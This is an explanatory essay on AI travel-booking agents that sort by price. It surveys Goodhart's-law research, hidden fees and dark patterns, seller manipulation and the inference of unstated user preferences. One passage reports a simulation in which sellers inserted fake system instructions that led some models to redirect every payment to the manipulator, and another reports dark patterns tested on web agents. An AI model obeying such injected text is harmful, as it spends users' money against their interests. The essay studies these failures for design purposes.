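El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system has a less extreme result. The measure underestimates how strongly past content shapes what users want, but it still has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scores highest on the measure achieves 986 on the goal, whereas the best candidate achieves 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing by a measure can lead to a very poor choice even when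 the correlation is much higher than the 0.5 in the normal example.

The names for these outcomes have changed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, and add "benign" for when the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the proxy fades among the top scores. The table applies each paper's definitions to the same outcomes.

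| As selection on the proxy gets stricter | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| The goal keeps rising while the correlation fades (normal errors) | weak | benign |
| The goal levels off below its maximum (exponential errors) | weak | weak |
| The goal rises, then falls back to average (independent power-law errors) | strong | weak |
| The goal falls to its minimum (errors largest for the worst options) | strong, or "infinite" if there is no minimum | strong |

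Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the errors are independent of the goal. This changes little for normal distributions. They state their result for goals that vary more than the errors do, but their formula implies that the goal keeps rising whenever it is positively correlated with the proxy. They then construct a case in which worse options tend to have larger errors. In that case the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail, so a thin tail doesn't help if the errors favour the worst options.

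For an agent that sorts by price, the discrepancy is mostly the part of the full cost that the price leaves out. At $30 an hour, it is $610 for flight A, $390 for B and $210 for C. The discrepancy is not independent noise, since a flight with a large one is slow or risky by definition. The results for independent errors therefore suit faulty quotes, while the dependent case is closer to fares that are correct and low for a reason. Neither applies exactly, because the theorems let the score rise without limit, whereas a fare can't normally go below zero, so no fare can be more than $480 below C's.

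### Stopping before the losses start

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop optimising if optimising harder helps at first and hurts later. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns behaviour that earns reward, using small artificial worlds such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random decision problems with up to 512 states. In each world, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard and tracked the true reward.

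As optimisation increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That percentage depends on the worlds and random rewards used, so it doesn't estimate how often this would happen with rewards that people design. But it is evidence against the idea that every imperfect proxy will eventually backfire.

Their explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and together these points fill a many-sided solid. A reward function is a direction, and behaviour earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. At first the agent can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face. Its new direction still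 raises the proxy reward, but the true reward falls if this direction is now more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, as it may be.

This suggests a stopping rule. If the true direction is known to be within 40 degrees of the proxy's, any step less than 50 degrees from the proxy's direction must still help, and the agent should stop at the first step that turns further than that. Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the drop. However, the agent may stop while further steps would still have helped, and it must know in advance some limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

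For the six flights, that limit would be a range for what the user's time is worth. The steps from the $720 nonstop down to flight C are safe whatever that value is, but the next step, to flight B, helps only if the user's time is worth less than $15 an hour. If the agent can't rule out a higher value, it should stop at C.

Later work has focused on the tails of the error distribution, where errors are largest, and on whether common safeguards still work there. Developers often restrain a model with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour (a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the distance). Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 result that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, because some behaviour will then always combine an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a small penalty and a low true reward. Limiting how far the model moves is therefore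 a weaker safeguard than it looks, unless something also limits the size of the errors.

### Whether harm is the default

Maier and colleagues make a much broader claim, that for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, the strong case "plausibly represents the default". In the strong case, the developer's utility becomes negatively correlated with the proxy and may even fall without limit. They argue that training never fully achieves its objective, because models are finite, data is limited and optimisation is imperfect. The objective also doesn't fully capture what the developer wants, so some discrepancy always remains. They think this discrepancy is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

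It is hard to dispute that some discrepancy always remains, but whether the outcome is benign or strong depends on the discrepancy's tail and on which options it favours, and neither follows from its existence. The conditions for a better outcome also aren't obviously narrow, since normally distributed errors and a positive correlation are enough for the benign case. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed two kinds of dependence between error and goal, and only the one they built to favour bad options produced the strong case. They call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in real applications, which suggests that this isn't yet known.

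The claim still has some support. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that systems that change their own environment, as recommenders do when they shape users' tastes, may generate heavy-tailed errors through feedback. They call this discussion "somewhat speculative", since their theorems assume an independence that probably doesn't hold in such systems. Errors that favour the worst options also occur in ordinary cases such as flight prices.

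On balance, the formal results support the weaker claim that developers can't rule out the strong case and shouldn't treat a good correlation as proof of safety. That may be reason enough for caution with a powerful system. Calling the strong case the default is a claim about how often it occurs, and the two papers on tails don't estimate that.

### What limits the search in practice

Cost may limit how widely a booking agent searches before any theorem becomes relevant. Ali (2026) notes in *The Two-Sided AI Squeeze That Only Travel Faces* that each search costs the airline or hotel money whether or not it leads to a booking. People eventually stop browsing, which kept this cost manageable, but agents don't stop. Skift cites a theoretical model in which agent searches push infrastructure costs to between $35 and $65 per booking, against a commission of $25 to $30. These figures come from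 one model, not from measurement, but if they are roughly right, sellers have good reason to limit agents' searches, while users who pay nothing for extra searches have little reason to do so.

One response, proposed by Amadeus's travel president, Decius Valmorbida, is to calculate answers to likely searches in advance and serve those to agents instead of answering every search live (Smith, 2026, *Amadeus Has an Answer for AI's Infinite Search Problem*). Smith also reports that many agents can't read fares on airline websites that rely heavily on JavaScript, so they use online travel agencies instead. Even a very long list may therefore leave out whole groups of fares.

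Using stored answers reduces the work of a wide search, but prices may change after the answers are stored. Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* makes a similar point about slow agents, since fares can expire while they work. The agent can catch most outdated or faulty quotes by checking the live price of the few flights it might buy.

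## Deciding which price to compare

A designer whose agent bought the €84 trip would probably start by making it sort by total price instead of fare, because the user then paid €40 for a bag. This change is worth making whatever else the agent does, since someone who asks for the cheapest flight surely means the cheapest after fees. It is harder than it sounds, because some charges depend on the user and sellers have some freedom in where they put the rest.

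### Adding up the charges

| | Flight | Hotel | Where the agent finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable charges | taxes, airline surcharges, the booking site's service fee | taxes, resort or cleaning fee, city tax | mostly in the displayed price, though a city tax payable at the desk may appear only in the small print |
| Charges this user will incur | bag, seat | parking, breakfast, extra guest | the seller's fee list, once the agent knows what the user needs |
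| Payment and currency | card surcharge, foreign transaction fee | the same | the checkout page and the terms of the user's card |
| Refund terms | cost of changing or cancelling | deadline for free cancellation | the fare rules or booking conditions |

For the New York user, the second row matters most. Flight A's $60 bag fee might be two $30 fees, one from each airline that carries the bag. An agent that assumed one bag fee per trip would then put A at $270 instead of $300. No website can display one total price that is correct for both this user and a traveller with only a backpack. The second traveller would pay $240 for A, $350 for B and still $480 for C, because C's fare includes a bag either way.

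Fees can make a hotel with a lower nightly rate cost more overall. Suppose one hotel charges $110 a night plus a nightly resort fee of $35, and another charges $135 a night with no fee. Three nights cost $435 at the first hotel and $405 at the second.

Payment costs are smaller and mostly matter when two sites sell the same flight. If one site sells flight C for $480 and another sells it in euros for the equivalent of $470, a card with a 3 percent foreign transaction fee raises the second price to about $484.

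Refund terms affect the cost only if the plan changes, so they belong in the full cost as a risk. If the second hotel also offers a non-refundable rate of $380, the user can save $25 by giving up the right to cancel. The refundable rate is cheaper on average if the chance of cancelling is above about 6 percent.

A designer should also test the agent on the total price the user will pay. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes a test in which agents choose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. The test checks separately whether the agent picked the lowest listed price and whether it picked the lowest total with delivery. An agent could pick the lowest listed price and still make its user pay more than necessary once delivery is added.

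An agent that calculates the price correctly can still pay too much at the checkout, where a site may have ticked a box for insurance or a better seat. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested web agents on such *dark patterns*, meaning designs that steer users towards something they didn't intend. One category, "sneaking", covers hidden fees, items added automatically and extras that the buyer has to deselect. On artificial websites, sneaking worked on agents in 50 to 86 percent of attempts, depending on the agent, and on people in 54.5 percent. On copies of the sites without dark patterns, the agents almost always completed the task and never got the unwanted outcome.

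These rates don't estimate how often an agent overpays on an ordinary site, because Cuvin and colleagues made the patterns harder to avoid after an agent had attempted the task, and the models date from 2025. People did about as badly as some of the agents on sneaking, though they did much better on dark patterns overall. As a simple defence that few people bother with, an agent can compare the amount on the final page with the total it calculated, and stop if the two differ.

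### What sellers have to display

The law settles part of the first row. The rules described here were in force at the end of 2025, and developers should check for later changes.

Since 2012, the US Department of Transportation has required advertised airfares to include all mandatory taxes and fees, but bags and seats count as optional. A 2024 rule would have made airlines and ticket sellers show bag and change fees alongside the fare, but a federal appeals court blocked it that July, and the department later said it would reconsider the rule. Since May 2025, a Federal Trade Commission rule has required advertised prices for hotels, short-term rentals and live-event tickets to include mandatory fees, such as resort fees. Sellers may still leave out government taxes, so an American hotel quote can be well below the bill.

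The EU's regulation on air services requires the displayed fare to include all unavoidable and foreseeable taxes, charges and fees. Airlines must disclose optional extras at the start of the booking, and customers must opt in to them. EU consumer law more generally bars sellers from charging for extras through pre-ticked boxes. The UK kept the air fare rule after leaving the EU, and its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, requires traders to include mandatory charges in the price they first show.

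All three systems distinguish mandatory charges from optional ones, which makes sense for a rule that has to apply to every buyer. But the New York user can't avoid the bag fee any more than an airport tax, so an agent that trusts a lawful display will still underestimate the cost of A by $60 and B by $40.

### How sellers respond to buyers who sort by price

Sellers adapted to price sorting long before there were AI agents. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) studies Pricewatch, a site that listed computer parts from cheapest to most expensive. It matches hourly prices for four types of memory module, collected between May 2000 and May 2001, with sales records from a retailer that ran two websites on the list.

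Demand for the cheapest modules was extremely sensitive to price. The estimated *price elasticity*, roughly the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent, ranged from −17.4 to −33.1 across the four types. For one common type it was −24.9, so raising the price by 1 percent, or about 67 cents on the average module, would cut sales by more than a fifth. Most of this sensitivity came from the website's place on the list. A drop from first to seventh reduced its sales of that module by 83 percent.

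With so much at stake, sellers moved part of the price into shipping fees. When Pricewatch sorted by item price alone, it was not uncommon for a seller to list a module at $1 and add $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch capped the fee for standard shipping at $11 and later sorted by price including shipping. Ellison and Ellison report that this seemed to work, at least for buyers who were happy with standard shipping.

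Other practices were harder to stop. Some sellers offered the listed product with no warranty and charged a return fee of 20 percent of the price. One warned that orders with standard shipping got lower priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Retailers also listed a poor module to attract buyers and then tried to sell them a better one. When one of the retailer's sites was first on a list for larger modules, 63 percent of the units it sold were the low-quality version, compared with 35 percent when it was tenth. Its average markup was about 12 percent, compared with the 3 to 6 percent expected from the price sensitivity of the cheapest modules alone.

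The evidence comes from one retailer selling one kind of product to unusually price-conscious customers, and the estimates for the better modules are often imprecise. But it is still useful to anyone designing a booking agent. Sorting by total price ended the $1 listing, but it gave sellers no reason to offer a better module. Some poor modules were only a dollar or two cheaper wholesale than more reliable ones, and sellers used them because a one-dollar difference could decide who was listed first.

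Airlines have gone through a similar change. American Airlines began charging $15 for a first checked bag in 2008, and most large US rivals followed. Delta introduced what became "basic economy" in 2012, and United and American added their own versions in 2017. These fares leave out things that used to come with a ticket, such as a free choice of seat or the right to make changes. Southwest, the best-known holdout on bag fees, began charging them in May 2025. US airlines collected more than $7 billion in bag fees in 2024, according to the US government, not counting charges for seats and other extras.

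Charging separately for extras such as bags can obscure the price of a flight, but it also means that a traveller with only a backpack no longer pays for other people's suitcases. Comparing a basic fare with a standard one on total price accounts for only some of the differences between them. The agent can add a seat fee to the basic fare, but it can't add a fee for the right to make changes if the airline doesn't sell that right.

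### What happens when fees appear late

The best evidence on how fee display affects human buyers comes from StubHub, a site where people resell event tickets. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment that the company ran on several million US visitors in August 2015. Half saw prices with all fees included from the start, while the other half saw the fees, roughly 15 percent, only at checkout.

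Visitors who saw the fees late spent 20.64 percent more on average. They were 14.1 percent more likely to buy, and those who bought spent 5.42 percent more, partly because they chose better seats. Many turned back when they saw the real price, and those who reached the final step were about 45 percent less likely than the other group to complete it. But enough extra people had reached that step to outweigh the loss. Even among people who had visited the site at least ten times, showing the fees late raised spending by 15 percent.

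Sellers also responded after StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. They listed better seats and set more of their prices at round numbers.

An agent that only sorts by price would mostly pick the same ticket under either design, because a fee of about 15 percent on every listing leaves the order almost unchanged. But it could exceed a price limit set by the user, since a $100 listing costs about $115 with the fee. With flights, the order can also change, because each airline sets its own bag fee and can move part of the fare into it, as in the earlier example of flight B.

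### Offers that are cheap because something is wrong

Unlike a real host, who can't keep renting out a flat below cost, a fraudster with no flat to rent can set any price, and has good reason to set one just below the genuine offers. An agent that sorts by total price therefore ranks the fraudulent listings first.

As with faulty quotes, searching more widely makes this worse. If one listing in 500 is fake and fakes are always cheaper than real listings, the cheapest listing will be fake about 2 percent of the time in a list of ten and about 86 percent of the time in a list of a thousand.

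Suppose a flat costs $90, a comparable hotel costs $140, and a replacement room on the night would cost $200 if the flat didn't exist. The flat's expected cost is $90 plus $200 times the chance of fraud, so it is the better deal only if that chance is below 25 percent. Most listings would be well below that. But a very low price is evidence of fraud, so the agent shouldn't use the site's average fraud rate.

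*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which each seller privately decides how good its product is, how good to claim it is, and whether to attach a warrant to it. An agent that compares only prices ignores all three decisions. It could at least insist on a payment method that lets users get their money back.

Merchants can also exploit the software directly. When Ellison and Ellison searched Yahoo's shopping site for a memory module in 2001, the five results listed as cheapest came from merchants who had got Yahoo's software to record a price of zero. The real prices, visible to anyone who clicked through, were 50 to 100 percent above Pricewatch's.

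*Hidden-city tickets* are a different case, because the flight is real and the price is correct. The traveller buys a ticket to a more distant city with a connection in the place they want to go, and leaves the airport there. Suppose a ticket from New York to Madrid via Lisbon costs $420, while the nonstop to Lisbon costs $480. Airlines' conditions commonly forbid skipping the last flight to get the lower fare, and an airline that notices may cancel the remaining flights, including the return, or demand the difference in fare. A more immediate problem for the New York user is that a checked bag would go to Madrid.

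An agent should exclude these tickets unless the user has agreed to the risk. Some travellers knowingly accept these terms, but an agent that buys such a ticket for a user who only asked for "cheapest" has broken a contract in the user's name.

### Sellers who target buying agents

An agent that reads descriptions as well as prices may avoid some bad offers, but sellers can then tailor their descriptions to the agent. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a sentence of marketing is worth. They showed language models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with matched prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

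Six of the cues won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices, so by a simple count they would have looked about equally strong. Measured in money, their effects ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent of the price. On a $480 flight, 21.4 percent would be about $103, though there is no particular reason to expect the same figure for flights. The instruction also matters. Buecheler and colleagues asked which product the model would recommend, not which was cheapest. An agent that sorts by total price in ordinary code would ignore the cues, which is an advantage of such a crude rule.

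*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents deal with each other. Agents for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, received proposals and paid. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, and a purchase that lacked any of them was worth nothing. The agents were told to find the cheapest offer that met every requirement.

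Many of the agents didn't compare prices at all. The first proposal to arrive won between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and in most tests the third almost never won. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest bias, in the contractor market, but still took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. A business selling to such agents would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its price.

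Customers' total benefit also fell when the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that poor matches filled the agents' working context and supplied more of the early proposals, which the agents then accepted. This is a different problem from optimising a bad proxy too hard.

The bias towards early proposals may matter less for flights, where a search usually returns a whole list at once. In the same market, the leading models showed almost no preference for businesses listed first in the search results. Developers can also prevent much of the bias with ordinary code that blocks payment until several offers have arrived or a deadline has passed. The models tested are from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

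Some businesses in the simulation claimed fake awards or inserted text disguised as a system instruction. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the false instructions often caused GPT-4o and two smaller models to redirect every payment to the manipulator.

Unlike these tests, the simulation in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) let sellers learn from their results. Six sellers learned how heavily to optimise their descriptions and how much to pay for prominence, while the platform learned how to rank them. The buying agent was a formula with built-in biases, including one towards products near the top of the list.

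When both sides adapted, consumers' benefit, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37.1 percent. When only the sellers adapted and the platform ranked by quality, it rose by 9.6 percent. In the model, better sellers earn higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions, so a polished description is a sign of quality. The result depends heavily on that assumption, which would fail in a market where a fraudster can write as well as anyone. A more robust conclusion is that control over the order of the list matters a great deal, since position bias alone produced a loss of 29.4 percent.

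### Who keeps the savings on fees

If agents avoid fees, sellers may raise the headline price. Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, using language models to play the renters, the assistants and six sellers. Each contract had a daily rate of around $70, a refuelling fee that only the driver could avoid, and a pre-ticked add-on that an assistant could cancel online. Half the renters received an assistant.

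When sellers couldn't change their terms, renters whose assistants could cancel the add-on themselves saved $13.70 per rental day. When sellers could respond, they raised their daily rates by about $4.40 and cut their fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that remaining saving came from assistants making sure renters booked a car instead of paying for taxis, which was unrelated to fees.

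Economic theory suggests that renters without assistants should pay for this through the higher rates. A simpler version of the model, with fixed rules in place of language models, predicted that they would pay an extra $3.60 a day. In the full simulation, their spending rose by only about $0.40, which is within the margin of error.

The simulated renters read the terms on 82.5 percent of days, whereas field studies find that well under 1 percent of shoppers open a licence agreement, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to real markets. The direction of the change is more believable, and mildly encouraging for anyone comparing prices, because the displayed price moves closer to the total if fees shrink and headline rates rise. But sellers can also respond more crudely, by making add-ons hard to cancel. Renters with assistants cancelled the add-on in time on 97 percent of rentals when the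 assistant could do it online, but on only 13 percent when the renter had to phone.

### What the total price still misses

Suppose the agent includes both bag fees, checks the final page, excludes fakes and hidden-city tickets, and waits for every offer. Flight A costs $300, B $390 and C $480, so the agent still buys A. In the Berlin version, it buys the nineteen-hour trip for €124 instead of the nonstop for €139.

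The repair protects the user from surprises, and on some lists it changes the choice, as it did with the two hotels. In the New York case, A is still $180 cheaper than C, down from $240, and there are no further charges to reverse the order.

The Magentic experiment included a rule with a similar flaw, which was to buy the cheapest meal from any restaurant with the right dishes, without checking for amenities such as outdoor seating. Several leading models did better, even with realistic, imperfect search, because each customer's request listed the amenities and the models could ask about them before paying. The New York user never mentioned travel time, but if that time is valued at $30 an hour, the regret from buying A is still $220.

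## Working out and asking for the preferences left unstated

An agent that has added up every charge still has to decide what the user meant by "cheapest". The word has at least four ordinary meanings, which lead to different choices among the three flights to Lisbon.

| Reading | What the user might have typed with more patience | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Strict objective | "The lowest total price, whatever the trip is like" | A, $300 |
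| Budget limit | "I have about $400, so find me something decent" | B, $390 |
| Tie-breaker | "A normal flight, and don't overpay for it" | C, $480, over a similar nonstop at $560 |
| Hint that money is tight | "I'll put up with some discomfort to save money" | A or B, depending on how much |

The user cares about price alone only on the strict reading. If the user means a budget limit, they would rule out any flight above a certain price. The agent has to find out what that price is, since the $400 in the table is a guess. If price is a tie-breaker, it decides only between flights that the user likes about equally.

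The hint about money gives reasons both for and against flight A. A user who is short of money will accept more hours of travel to save a given sum, which favours flight A. But they are also least able to pay $400 for a new seat if they miss a connection, which counts against it.

The rest of the request sometimes makes clear which reading the user intends. A user who types "cheapest nonstop" has thought about connections and doesn't want one, and a user who types "cheapest, I don't care how long it takes" wants the lowest fare however long the trip is. But "cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday" fits all four readings. To choose among them, the agent needs some account of why a person with a given preference would have typed those words.

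### Treating the request as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function, the score that her robot will try to maximise. It rewards reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. Alice pictures only dirt and grass, so she doesn't mention lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward literally, it may go straight through.

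Their remedy is to treat the reward that Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants, not as the definition of it. The robot starts from the surroundings she had in mind when she wrote it. For each thing she might truly want, it works out how well the written reward would have served her *in those surroundings*. The central assumption is that she is more likely to write a reward the better it would have worked there:

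P(written reward | true preference) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour)

The number β stands for how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true preference, given the reward she wrote. If two preferences make her reward equally likely, the robot learns nothing about which one she has. Alice's surroundings contained no lava, so she was equally likely to write this reward whether she wanted to avoid lava or didn't care about it. The robot should therefore stay as unsure about lava as it was before.

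In the Lisbon case, the lava corresponds to flight A's *self-transfer*, a change between flights on separate tickets. Suppose the user was picturing the sort of list they usually see, the four nonstops from $480 to $720. On that list, "cheapest" works equally well whether they value an hour at $5 or $30, and whether they would pay nothing or $500 to avoid a self-transfer. The agent therefore can't infer either preference from the request, and if it bought flight A, it would be relying on an instruction the user gave for other flights.

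The result is quite different if the user had flights like A in mind. Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to the value of an hour, *v*, being $5, 0.3 to $12 and 0.4 to $30. For simplicity, suppose also that the user could only have typed "cheapest" or "shortest", and that β is 0.02 per dollar. A user for whom "cheapest" is $80 better than "shortest" would type "cheapest" about 83 percent of the time.

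| Flights the user had in mind | *v* = $5 | *v* = $12 | *v* = $30 | Lowest expected full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four nonstops | 30% | 30% | 40% | C |
| Either list, equally likely | 40% | 32% | 28% | B |
| A, B and C | 63% | 36% | 1% | A |

So a user who had a nineteen-hour self-transfer in mind when they typed "cheapest" should probably get one. A beats B by only about $3 in the last row, and B beats C by only about $4 in the middle one, so a different β could change the winner. But regardless of these details, the word is strong evidence about a trade-off only if the user was thinking about that trade-off when they typed it.

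Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret ordinary sentences. Most listeners who hear "some of the apples are red" infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, a user who wanted the lowest price regardless of travel time might have added "however long it takes". But the omission is weak evidence if the user was picturing nonstop flights and so had no reason to mention travel time.

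One of their approximations suggests a rule of thumb for designers. The robot works out how it would have behaved under the written reward in the original surroundings, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it. If a user asks for the cheapest flight while picturing nonstops, an agent following this rule would interpret the request as "something like flight C".

The method also covers cases where two measures used to match but no longer do. In one version of the experiment, two sensors give the same readings wherever Alice has tested the robot but different readings for lava, so when she rewards one sensor's reading, she could equally have meant the other's. "Lowest fare" is ambiguous in the same way if every fare the user has compared included a bag. The lowest fare was then always the lowest total price too, and the agent can't tell from the wording which one the user cares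 about.

In tests on small grid worlds, the robot that reasoned this way drove into lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no label for lava and only 50 raw sensor readings. All the methods did much worse when software first sorted each square into one of the known types, because it labelled some lava as the target. A booking agent has a similar problem if its search tool reports a self-transfer as an ordinary connection.

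The robot dealt with its remaining uncertainty by planning for the worst of the rewards it still considered plausible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. Worst-case planning also needs a baseline to compare each plan with. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there whenever it is unsure, which for a booking agent would mean never buying a ticket.

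A harder problem for flights is that the agent has to guess what the user was picturing, whereas the robot knows where Alice tested it. The agent must also have thought of the missing feature. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, keeps the central assumption and requires only that the agent can hold and update a probability for each possible preference. An agent that has never considered that anyone might mind a self-transfer has no such probability to update. People may also make systematic mistakes, such as regularly underestimating how unpleasant a night in an airport is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors of that kind to future work.

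### What developers tell their models about intent

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and neither company wants its models to take requests purely literally. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's announcements, the 29 October 2026 revision of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also adds guidance on memory and personalisation.

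OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. Where the user hasn't stated a preference, the Spec supplies defaults, which the post describes as a "best guess" that the user can override. An agent filling in details should also favour reversible steps and avoid unpleasant surprises, and booking a non-refundable self-transfer does neither.

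An earlier version of OpenAI's Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. It advises the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. Buying flight A is such an action, because it is right only if the user values an hour at less than $8.33.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 distinguishes what a person asks for from the aim behind it, and from standards the person would expect without mentioning them. Under it, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. In the Lisbon case, the request is the lowest price, the aim is a weekend in Lisbon, and one unstated standard is not having to sleep on an airport floor.

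Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI states that the Spec isn't a claim about how its models already behave. They include instructions for an agent to look for the user's intent, but they can't specify how much a particular user's time is worth.

### Whether to look past the wording at all

Capable models already seem to understand what people mean, so all this may seem laborious to anyone who has used a recent chatbot. A good model can mostly think of the four readings without Bayes' rule. OpenAI similarly accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective measures of success, such as mathematics.

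However, an agent can understand the sentence without knowing *v*, which can differ widely between two users who type the same words. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't tell a model which trade-offs to make between values. With flights, the agent mostly lacks information, which a capable agent could get from the user's calendar or past trips, or by asking. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect capable models to ask well, but it doesn't show that they can do without asking.

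A serious objection is that the agent guesses too much. A user who wants the cheapest flight has said so, and an agent that buys something nicer is being paternalistic with their money. If the user values an hour at $5 and the agent buys flight C, the user pays $180 more than necessary and the regret is $80. This mistake would also mainly affect people with little money, because an agent that fills gaps with average figures will overestimate what they would pay for comfort.

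The complaint is right about an agent that silently buys flight C, but not about inferring preferences in general. Paternalism means overriding what a person wants for their own good, whereas the agent here is trying to find out what they want. If this user would choose A after seeing all three flights, buying C is a mistake by the agent's own standard. Taking the word literally isn't neutral either, because it spends the user's money on the assumption that *v* is below $8.33. Once a user has said that they don't mind how long the trip takes, the agent should accept that and not raise it again with every booking.

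### What a question is worth

The agent can ask the user, but that takes the user's time, so the agent needs some idea of what an answer would be worth. The full costs below use the three values of *v* and the starting probabilities given above.

| Value of an hour | Probability | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.3 | **$435** | $455 | $515 |
| $12 | 0.3 | $568 | **$546** | $564 |
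| $30 | 0.4 | $910 | $780 | **$690** |
| Expected full cost | | $664.90 | $612.30 | **$599.70** |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is flight C, with an expected cost of $599.70. If it knew *v* before buying, it could pick the best flight in each row, and the expected cost would be 0.3 × $435 + 0.3 × $546 + 0.4 × $690 = $570.30. A question that revealed *v* exactly would therefore save the user $29.40 on average. At the average *v* of $17.10 an hour, a minute spent answering it costs the user about 29 cents.

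All of that value comes from cases where the answer changes the purchase. A user with *v* = $5 saves $80 by getting A instead of C, and a user with *v* = $12 saves $18 by getting B. A user with *v* = $30 gains nothing, because they would have got C anyway. Any question can be tested by whether its answer could change the purchase. Asking about a window seat, for example, has no value at this stage if all three flights have one.

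The value also depends on what the agent would have done without the answer. If it was about to buy flight A because it sorts by price, the same answer is worth $664.90 − $570.30 = $94.60. An agent that is certain *v* is $30 will calculate that the question is worth nothing. That result will be wrong whenever the certainty is misplaced, because the calculation depends on how accurately the agent has judged its own uncertainty about *v*.

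Few people could say what an hour of their time is worth, so the agent could ask something more concrete, such as "Would you pay $180 more to arrive twelve hours sooner and avoid separate tickets?" A user with *v* = $5 says no and gets A. The other two say yes and get C, though the one with *v* = $12 only narrowly prefers it. The expected cost falls to $575.70, so the question is worth $24 of the possible $29.40. A second question could separate the two users who said yes. It would add at most $5.40, which is still more than 29 cents, but a third or fourth question would soon be about things that can't change the booking.

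Asking is worth much less when users answer carelessly. If they answer the $180 question wrongly one time in five, asking it is worth only about $8. In that case, the agent should buy B when a user says no, because some of the people who say no would badly regret flight A.

### How well agents ask

Several research groups have tested whether agents find out what travellers leave unsaid. The earliest test described here is *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A language model plays a traveller who needs some combination of flight, hotel, apartment, rental car and restaurant, and who at first gives only the basic facts of the trip. When the agent asks about the right subject, the traveller reveals a preference indirectly. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule and a liking for routes with little transit time. If the conversation makes no progress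 for several turns, the traveller volunteers a preference.

The eleven models did poorly. In the main test, which allowed one choice per item, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences, 34.3 percent, but only 26.3 percent through its own questions. GPT-4o uncovered 24.1 percent through its questions, and Llama 3.1 8B only 8.1 percent. Allowing longer conversations didn't reliably improve the models' choices.

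Uncovering preferences and booking well were also partly separate skills. GPT-4o made the best choices even though it uncovered fewer preferences than Claude 4 Sonnet. When Qian and colleagues let models offer several options for each item and scored only the best one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, while the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27 to 15 percent. Its score seems to have risen because it offered more options, which an agent that has to buy one flight can't do.

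The figures are low partly because the simulated traveller is evasive. A real traveller will often just say yes or no when asked whether they mind a connection.

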